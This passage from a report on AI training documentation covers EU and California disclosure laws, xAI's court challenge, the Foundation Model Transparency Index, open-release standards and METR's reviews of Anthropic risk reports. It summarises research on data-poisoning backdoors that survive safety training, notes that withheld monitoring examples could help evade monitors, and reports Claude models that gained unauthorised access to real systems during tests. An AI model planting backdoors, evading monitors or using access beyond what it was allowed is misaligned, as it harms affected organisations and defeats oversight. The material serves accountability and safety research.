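| How the developer obtained and selected data | about 300 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Data processing | about 300 words | all three |
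| Amount of data | two significant figures | AI Office (national authorities see one figure) |
| Total operations | two significant figures | AI Office (national authorities see the order of magnitude) |
| Training time | days, and chip-days for each type of chip | AI Office (national authorities see a range of months) |
| Energy | megawatt-hours to two significant figures | AI Office, national authorities |

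Developers give product builders their entries in the form without being asked, and normally have 14 days to answer further questions. Regulators must request their entries, stating the legal basis and purpose, and must keep the information confidential. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing parts of the form but does not require it.

The AI Office's figures are good enough for a rough check of a compute claim. The 70-billion-parameter model in the section on infrastructure took 6.3×10²⁴ operations for pretraining, or about 180,000 H100 chip-days at 40% of peak speed. The form requires only one significant figure for chip-days, so the developer could enter 2×10⁵, which covers 150,000 to 250,000 chip-days, or 5.2×10²⁴ to 8.6×10²⁴ operations at the same efficiency. The Office would notice if the developer had halved its total, but probably not if it had left out a tenth. The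 form also has no separate entries for the number format or the share of peak speed, so the check depends on whether the developer mentions them in its description of the method.

National authorities receive less detailed information. A developer that used 9.1×10²⁴ operations might give the order of magnitude as 10²⁴ or, rounding to the nearest power of ten, as 10²⁵, which is the threshold for systemic risk.

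Of the entries on the form, the authenticity entry comes closest to being mechanically checkable. If the weights are downloadable, anyone can hash the files and compare the result with the entry. For a hosted model, the developer can enter a web address instead, but the model behind that address may change. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes of this kind.

Developers who follow the Code have to update the form when the model changes and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model went on the market. This rule doesn't require them to keep the training data, checkpoints or logs for ten years. They must also protect the documentation from "unintended alterations". That wording doesn't cover a developer deliberately editing its own records, which is the problem that hash chains and outside timestamps address.

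A company that fine-tunes a model documents only its own changes and names the model it started from. Someone tracing the model back to its original data would need documents from every company in the chain.

### Extra documents for systemic-risk models

Article 53 mentions testing and evaluation results for every model, but neither the form nor the part of Annex XI that applies to all models has an item for them. Only the annex's second part requires results. Under it, developers of models with systemic risk must describe in detail how they evaluate the model, including the criteria, metrics and results. Where applicable, they must also describe adversarial testing by their own staff or outsiders, changes such as alignment training and fine-tuning, and how the software components fit together.

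A detailed description could cover much of what an attack test depends on, including the system prompt, the judge and the number of attempts, but the annex doesn't mention any of these. The Code's Safety and Security chapter is more specific, committing developers to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. Five samples show what the test items look like and how the model answers, but give little information about how often replies are harmful. If 2% of replies are harmful, five random samples have only about a 10% chance of including one.

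The European Commission lists 21 signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Signing the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### The public summary of training content

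The training-content summary is the only one of these EU documents that is public. Developers fill in a template that the Commission published in July 2025. The template has three parts, covering general information, data sources, and data processing.

In the part on sources, the developer names the large public datasets it used, states whether it licensed data from rights holders, and says whether it trained on user data. For web crawling, it names its crawlers, gives the collection period and lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from them. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For synthetic data, it names the general-purpose models that generated the text, which helps trace the data's origin. In the part on processing, the developer describes how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

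A newspaper can use the list to see whether its website was a major source. The owner of a small blog will probably find nothing, because the blog falls outside the top 10% even if the crawler copied every page. Readers also can't tell from the list which of a domain's pages survived filtering. The middle size range for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so two datasets in that range can differ in size by a factor of 10,000.

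### California's two laws

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of their training data. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, they must do so again before each new release or substantial modification, and the requirement also covers systems released since 2022. Retraining or fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it does it (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models, but it exempts some security, aviation and defence systems.

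The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the law's twelve topics. Six of them need a description, a number or a date:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
- the number of data points, for which ranges are enough;
- the types of data points;
- the period of collection;
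- the dates when the developer first used the datasets.

For the other six, a developer has to say whether the datasets contain material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether it bought or licensed them, whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information, whether it cleaned or modified them and for what purpose, and whether it used synthetic data. A developer can answer most of these in one sentence without identifying any dataset.

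The collection period is worth requiring because most of the dataset papers that Arda and colleagues examined omit it. The number of data points is less informative because the law doesn't define "data point." A corpus of 15 trillion tokens might also contain 15 billion documents, and a developer could report either number. The EU form avoids this problem by requiring developers to state the unit.

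California's SB 53 covers safety testing, which AB 2013 does not, and it also took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When they release such a model, they must publish a short report with its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also publish the safety framework they follow and send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally.

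SB 53 has more careful rules on secrecy than AB 2013. A developer may remove trade secrets or security-sensitive details from its published documents, but must describe, as far as it can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

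The threshold may exclude many leading models. If Kaplan's figures use SB 53's method of counting computation, the law required no release report for most of the Claude models released in 2026, because they took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### Other countries and states

China's rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to tell inspecting authorities the source, size and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of the largest models to assess risks and report to the government on how they manage those risks. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, takes effect in January 2027.

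### How the duties compare with a rerun

None of the EU or California documents includes the exact data, code and settings in Hatta's minimum record.

| Kind of record | What a rerun needs | EU AI Act | AB 2013 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | every document in training order, with the processing code | descriptions and totals for regulators; main sources for the public | public summary on twelve topics | nothing |
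| Infrastructure | chips, software versions, division of work, restarts | operations, chip-days and energy, for regulators | nothing | nothing |
| Algorithm | code, settings, seeds, checkpoints, grader logs | about 600 words on methods and reasons, for regulators | nothing | nothing |
| Tests | requests, replies, verdicts, harness, environment | for systemic-risk models, methods and results, for regulators | nothing | public summaries of risk assessments and results |

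The algorithm row has the widest gap. A 400-word account of a whole training process could easily leave out all five small changes that made such a difference to the *DAPO* team's score. It could also leave out which text the graders saw, although a claim about readable reasoning depends on that detail.

Rounded totals also leave large differences in the data unrecorded. A total reported as 1.5×10¹³ tokens could be anything from 14.5 to 15.5 trillion, a range equal to about a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor.

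Short descriptions are adequate for deciding which developers to question, and a regulator would struggle to use 15 billion manifest entries. The drafters were not trying to make reruns possible. The Code also commits developers to supplying any additional information the AI Office needs for its tasks, and the Act lets the Commission seek access to a model and its source code to evaluate the model. These powers are useful only if the detailed records still exist, which the form's retention rule does not ensure.

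### The first EU requests

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2 December). Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

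Mätzler considers the requests' title, "Simple request for information", misleading. He infers from them that the Office expects developers to have worked out whether their models fall under the Act, drafted the documentation, and signed the Code or found another way to comply. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and product builders. These could matter as much as the requests, since an employee or customer may notice a false entry that looks plausible on the form.

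### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's law faced a constitutional challenge even before its duties began. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in 2025 to block it, and in January 2026 asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three arguments:

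- Details of its datasets are trade secrets, so forcing xAI to publish them takes its property without compensation.
- The law compels xAI to speak, which violates the First Amendment.
- The law is too vague, because it doesn't make clear which datasets it covers or how much detail is enough.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he accepted that xAI had standing to sue, partly because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it, but found the property claim too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

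The outcome of the free speech claim depended on how strictly the court should examine the law. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling reason and a closely fitted rule. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they inform people who are choosing between products. He therefore applied an intermediate test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. xAI had argued that consumers care how a model performs and have little use for details of its training data. Bernal answered that before relying on a model, someone might reasonably want to know whether it was trained on certain medical data.

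The ruling left the law open to further challenge. The Volokh Conspiracy's extracts show that Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" of xAI winning on free speech and thought evidence might yet show that the summaries are of limited use. He also did not decide whether data used in "development" means more than data used in "training". The answer could determine whether test sets belong in the summary.

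xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the case in his own court until the appeal is over, and developers still have to publish their summaries in the meantime.

The appeal could also affect laws that cover more than training data. In Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, supporters of AB 2013 who filed a brief in the case warn that an xAI victory would be "a roadmap" for attacking SB 53 and New York's law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts have similar worries. The court could also allow some disclosure requirements and block others. In November it let California require companies to report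 greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

### Vague summaries and trade secrets

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the summaries required by disclosure laws are too vague to hold anyone to account. OpenAI's summary, for example, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, a description that would fit almost any large developer.

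Orr's second criticism would apply even to a complete list of contents, because such a list doesn't explain why the developer included one source and left out another. Developers don't disclose how their crawlers choose which pages to fetch, and research on crawling suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Documentation written afterwards also makes improvised decisions look orderly, so readers can't see where the developer could have chosen differently.

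The second criticism is stronger, but it applies more to the public documents than to the confidential ones. The EU form has an entry for the reasons behind key training choices, though 200 words allow only a sentence or two on each. AB 2013 requires developers to state the purpose of the datasets and of any cleaning. Neither law requires developers to record their reasons when they make a decision. Under the Code, the documentation has to exist by the time the model goes on the market, which may be months after the decision. A dated decision log, like the notes engineers keep on changes to the learning rate, would come closer to what Orr wants.

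Some of the vagueness was deliberate. The law firm ECJ notes that California's legislature replaced a requirement to describe each dataset with one for a "high-level summary", recognising that the choice of datasets might itself be proprietary. The firm still doubts that a single summary of all datasets satisfies the law, since a bare list of sources would not show who supplied which dataset.

Developers argue that more detail would mainly help their rivals. In its motion, xAI says that it spends heavily on finding good data that competitors don't use, and that competitors, unlike consumers, have the means to exploit a description of it. In its reply brief in the appeal, xAI adds that competitors could learn what to collect from even a partial account of sources. California answers that xAI has not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. The commercial worry is reasonable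 for an unusual source or a recipe for mixing sources, but much weaker for facts such as the collection period or whether the data include personal information. AB 2013 makes the problem harder than it needs to be because it gives developers no way to disclose sensitive details confidentially, whereas the EU lets regulators see what the public can't.

Disclosing details about training data also invites lawsuits. Orr observes that copyright cases have given developers a reason to say little about their data, since a named source can become evidence. But staying vague gives limited protection, because a court can order a developer to disclose individual works. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that in one copyright case, Meta listed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge said the likelihood that this was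 all "seems rather fanciful to me". A developer with a complete manifest of its training data, timestamped by an outside party before the lawsuit, could let a court's expert search it to determine whether such a list is complete.

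## What developers publish and what they withhold

Developers may publish far more than these laws require, but few do. The broadest measure of current practice is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each for one kind of public information about the company or its main model. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image models, each scored 14.

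Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the reports, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. The scores measure how much a company disclosed, not whether the disclosures were accurate.

### Few companies publish enough for a rerun

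The indicators range from terms of use to water consumption, so a company can earn a high total without letting outsiders rebuild its model or repeat its tests. AI21 Labs came third with 66 points, although it earned none of the five points for the size, makeup and availability of its training data. The results for individual kinds of record are more informative:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
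|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Enough about the data for outsiders to replicate them | 1 or 2 |
| Total operations in the final training run | 2 |
| Code for training and running the model | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and capability tests | 0 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
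| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Measured effect of safety measures | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those measurements | 0 |

IBM is the only company known to have described its data well enough for others to replicate it. Writer, which sells models to businesses, may have done so too, because it earned two of the five points for data and the published results identify only one of them.

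To repeat a test, an outsider needs the code, the prompts, the judge's version, the sampling settings and the exact model. The table only considers code and prompts, so it probably overstates how many tests anyone could repeat. At least six companies had no public protocol for naming and retiring versions of their models.

The zero for overlap with test data is hard to excuse, because a developer can search its training data for test questions and publish the share of them it found without revealing any of the data.

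IBM's score shows that a commercial company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But IBM estimates that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million to build, so it risked much less by disclosing than a company that spends a hundred times as much would. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose least about the models that probably used the most compute. The index is based at Stanford's AI institute, which has partnerships with IBM and Google. The researchers disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the scores.

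IBM's cost breakdown lists $4 million for data processing, $2 million for the search for good settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for post-training. A compute figure for the final pretraining run would therefore cover only about a fifth of the spending.

### How much disclosure declined

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but much of this drop comes from changes to the index. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and nine stayed the same. The researchers also made several of the others stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

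The mix of companies changed too. The index scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and they averaged 21.5 points. The nine companies that appeared in both editions lost only five or six points on average, but Mistral fell by 37 points and Meta by 29, while IBM rose by 31 and Writer by 16.

The best evidence of a real decline in disclosure is that companies have stopped publishing specific information they used to publish. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported 1.2 trillion training tokens and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. Neither company disclosed that information in 2025. Meta had reported using 16,000 chips for an earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave only the chip type and the total chip-hours.

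The share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that write their own reports can include information they have not published elsewhere, and they scored about twice as high as the others. A low score can therefore reflect unwillingness to submit a report as well as secrecy.

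The website still lists the December 2025 edition as the newest. It covers models from early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and the researchers finished it before the EU could enforce its documentation rules. They expect the public summaries of training data that the EU requires to raise scores in later editions.

### Weights without records

Five of the 13 companies let anyone download their model's weights. This makes tests easier to repeat, but the weights don't reveal which documents the developer used, what it filtered out or what its graders rewarded.

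Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the open-source definition requires. The gap affects many users, because eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. Mozilla's count does not cover every open model, though. In the report's introduction, Mozilla's chief technology officer praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code.

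Mozilla lists ten criteria beside its count, but they come from the older definition of open-source software and don't mention training data. The requirement for a data recipe comes from the *Open Source AI Definition*, which the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains both definitions, published in October 2024. To meet it, a developer has to release three things under terms that let anyone use, study, change and share the system:

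- the weights;
- the complete code for processing the data, training the model and running it;
- enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item includes where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them, and where others can get the parts that are public or for sale. Developers do not have to release the data. Critics objected that nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without its data. The Open Source Initiative answered that requiring the data would exclude models trained on material that developers can't legally share, such as medical records. The definition supports building a similar model but does not guarantee an exact rebuild.

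The *Model Openness Framework*, which White and colleagues proposed in 2024, grades releases instead of setting a single pass mark. Each class includes everything in the class above it in this table:

| Class | What the developer releases | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| III, open model | weights, architecture, test results, descriptions of the model and data | run and test the model |
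| II, open tooling | code for training, running and testing the model, with the test data | repeat the developer's tests, train a similar model on other data |
| I, open science | training data, data-processing code, intermediate checkpoints, research paper | search the data, rerun parts of the training |

The grades make it harder for a company to present a Class III release as fully open. Neither standard specifically requires a log of restarts or of the text each grader received, so a release could reach the top class and still leave out the records an investigator would need to find a mistake like Anthropic's exposed reasoning.

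### What the fullest releases contain

A few groups publish nearly all of these records. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released its OLMo 3 models in November 2025 with the data, code and checkpoints for every stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Ai2 also offers OlmoTrace, a tool that searches the training data for passages that exactly match parts of a model's reply. A match shows that the model trained on those words, but it may have learned them from several documents or produced them without relying on any particular document.

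The developers of Apertus, the Swiss model, published their datasets and the scripts that prepared them. They also applied website owners' later opt-outs to pages that crawlers had collected years earlier. Because the scripts and data are public, a website owner can check whether the developers honoured an opt-out.

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, publishes its work in progress. Researchers describe experiments on a public page before running them, and failed experiments stay online. Even an otherwise complete release of a finished model usually omits abandoned runs, which readers need to judge how much the developer inflated the reported result by choosing the best one.

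Researchers have used the OLMo records to study whether an attack planted in pretraining survives later safety training, a question that Souly and colleagues left open. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) added poisoned documents to Dolma, OLMo's public training corpus. They used this corpus and OLMo's design to train models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, then put the models through standard post-training.

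With 0.1% of the data poisoned, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. The simplest attack, a gibberish trigger like the one Souly and colleagues used, survived even with only 0.001% of the data poisoned. The fourth attack, a trigger phrase meant to switch off refusals, did not measurably survive. The models trained on about 100 billion tokens, far fewer than commercial models do, so the percentages may not apply to larger runs. The team needed more than the weights for this experiment because it had to change the corpus and train again.

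These projects show that publishing full records is practical. They are weaker evidence about how much a leading company would lose by doing the same, because they depend largely on public or charitable money and don't have to protect a lead over competitors.

### What METR could learn from private records

A developer can show a record to an outside reviewer instead of publishing it. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August with some passages redacted. In it, Anthropic argues that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report.

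Their best guess in October was that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their agreement with the conclusion therefore gives little reassurance about more capable models.

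The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Publishing them could help people evade the monitor, but leaving them out made the public evidence look more favourable than the full evidence. A developer can reduce this bias by publishing how many failures it withheld and how serious they were.

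Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the report, so they could not independently find incidents that Anthropic had missed or left out. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during Anthropic's check, but readers would have more reason to trust a review that the developer could not block.

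METR has had broader access on other occasions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could judge what the public was missing. A May 2026 review by METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about models that automate AI research. METR then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. Outside reviewers can therefore get a record corrected, which would have been difficult for someone who had read only the public version.

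In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff company computers, workspace, and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team has. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). It could still redact non-public information from the two assessments that METR published in November.

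One of them, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the other assessment, METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it. With wider access, METR could question a specific judgement, but it could not settle questions that the records left open.

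### Testing the reasons for secrecy

Companies most often cite competition as their reason for withholding information. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected the company's competitive advantage. Google was more specific, arguing that competitors could work out how it trains its models by combining the number of operations with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data.

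The arithmetic partly supports Google. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so anyone who knows that a model took 6.3×10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens can calculate that it has about 70 billion parameters. The compute total alone reveals much less, and an upper bound, like the one Kaplan gave for most Claude models, reveals even less. A reviewer who promises confidentiality can see all three numbers without helping a competitor, so competition is a weak reason to withhold a training recipe from an auditor, even though it is a good reason to withhold it from the public.

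Google also warned that attackers could use a list of its data sources to decide what to poison. This concern is reasonable for an obscure website that the company crawls every month, but much less convincing for Wikipedia or the large public crawls, which attackers would target anyway. A developer can also stop collecting from a source before naming it, because nobody can poison a copy the developer has already saved.

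The risk of lawsuits is harder to address. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Showing a list of training data only to an auditor gives limited protection, because a court may order the auditor to hand over notes or copies. The auditor can reduce this risk by asking a narrow question. For example, to measure how much the training data overlaps with a safety test, the auditor can run the search on the developer's computers and leave with only the number of matches. Withholding information for fear of lawsuits protects the company rather than the public, and the same fear gives developers a reason not to keep records.

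Companies sometimes cite security to withhold more than they need to. Eight of the 13 companies publicly described how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cited security as a reason to withhold other information. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security. Sending a reviewer a copy of more sensitive details, such as network maps, gives thieves another place to steal them from, but the reviewer can avoid this by reading them at the developer's office.

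The risk of misuse is the best reason to withhold some records, such as a list of attacks that still work, from the public, but a poor reason to withhold them from a vetted reviewer, as METR's use of the withheld monitoring examples shows. The reviewer can publish a conclusion without repeating the examples, though readers then have to trust the reviewer's judgement.

Lack of staff time is a more ordinary obstacle. One company told the index's researchers that its team was too busy to write a report, although companies had four weeks and could request up to two more. Restricted review doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because someone has to find the records, remove private information and answer questions.

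AI agents can reduce the work. For the six companies that did not write their own reports, Wan and colleagues had an agent search the same public sources as their own team. On average, the agent found information the team had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found for eight. It was weakest on training data and compute, where the answers are often deep in a few long documents. Experts still had to check whether its findings were relevant. A developer's own agent could also search internal logs, if they exist.

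### Private records and missing records

When a public report leaves an entry blank, the developer may be withholding the record or may never have made it. A court, regulator or reviewer can examine a withheld record years later, but nobody can recover a batch order or grader input that the software never saved.

Some private records are very large. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident,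 from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This result depends on how well the first scan worked and on a Claude model's judgement of other Claude models, so people should also check a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. Nobody could have found the January incident in August if Anthropic had deleted the transcripts. The company noticed its mistake while preparing the records for an outsider, so restricted review can be useful regardless of what the reviewer finds.

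Other information may never have reached the developer. IBM and Writer reported to the index that they know little about how heavily people use their models, because other companies run them. Google attributed some of its gaps to the lack of a standard method for measuring environmental effects. The index sometimes awards a point to a company that admits it lacks information and names the organisation that has it, which encourages developers to explain gaps.

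Anthropic's standard answer, that the information is proprietary, is less helpful because it suggests that a record exists without confirming it for any particular item. When a developer discloses nothing for the indicator on overlap with test data, readers can't tell whether it measured the overlap and disliked the result, measured it and withheld the result out of habit, or never measured it.

Transparency reports could state whether each record was published, withheld for a given reason, or not kept. To support a claim that a record was withheld, a developer could publish a dated hash of the file, and a reviewer could later ask to see the file itself.
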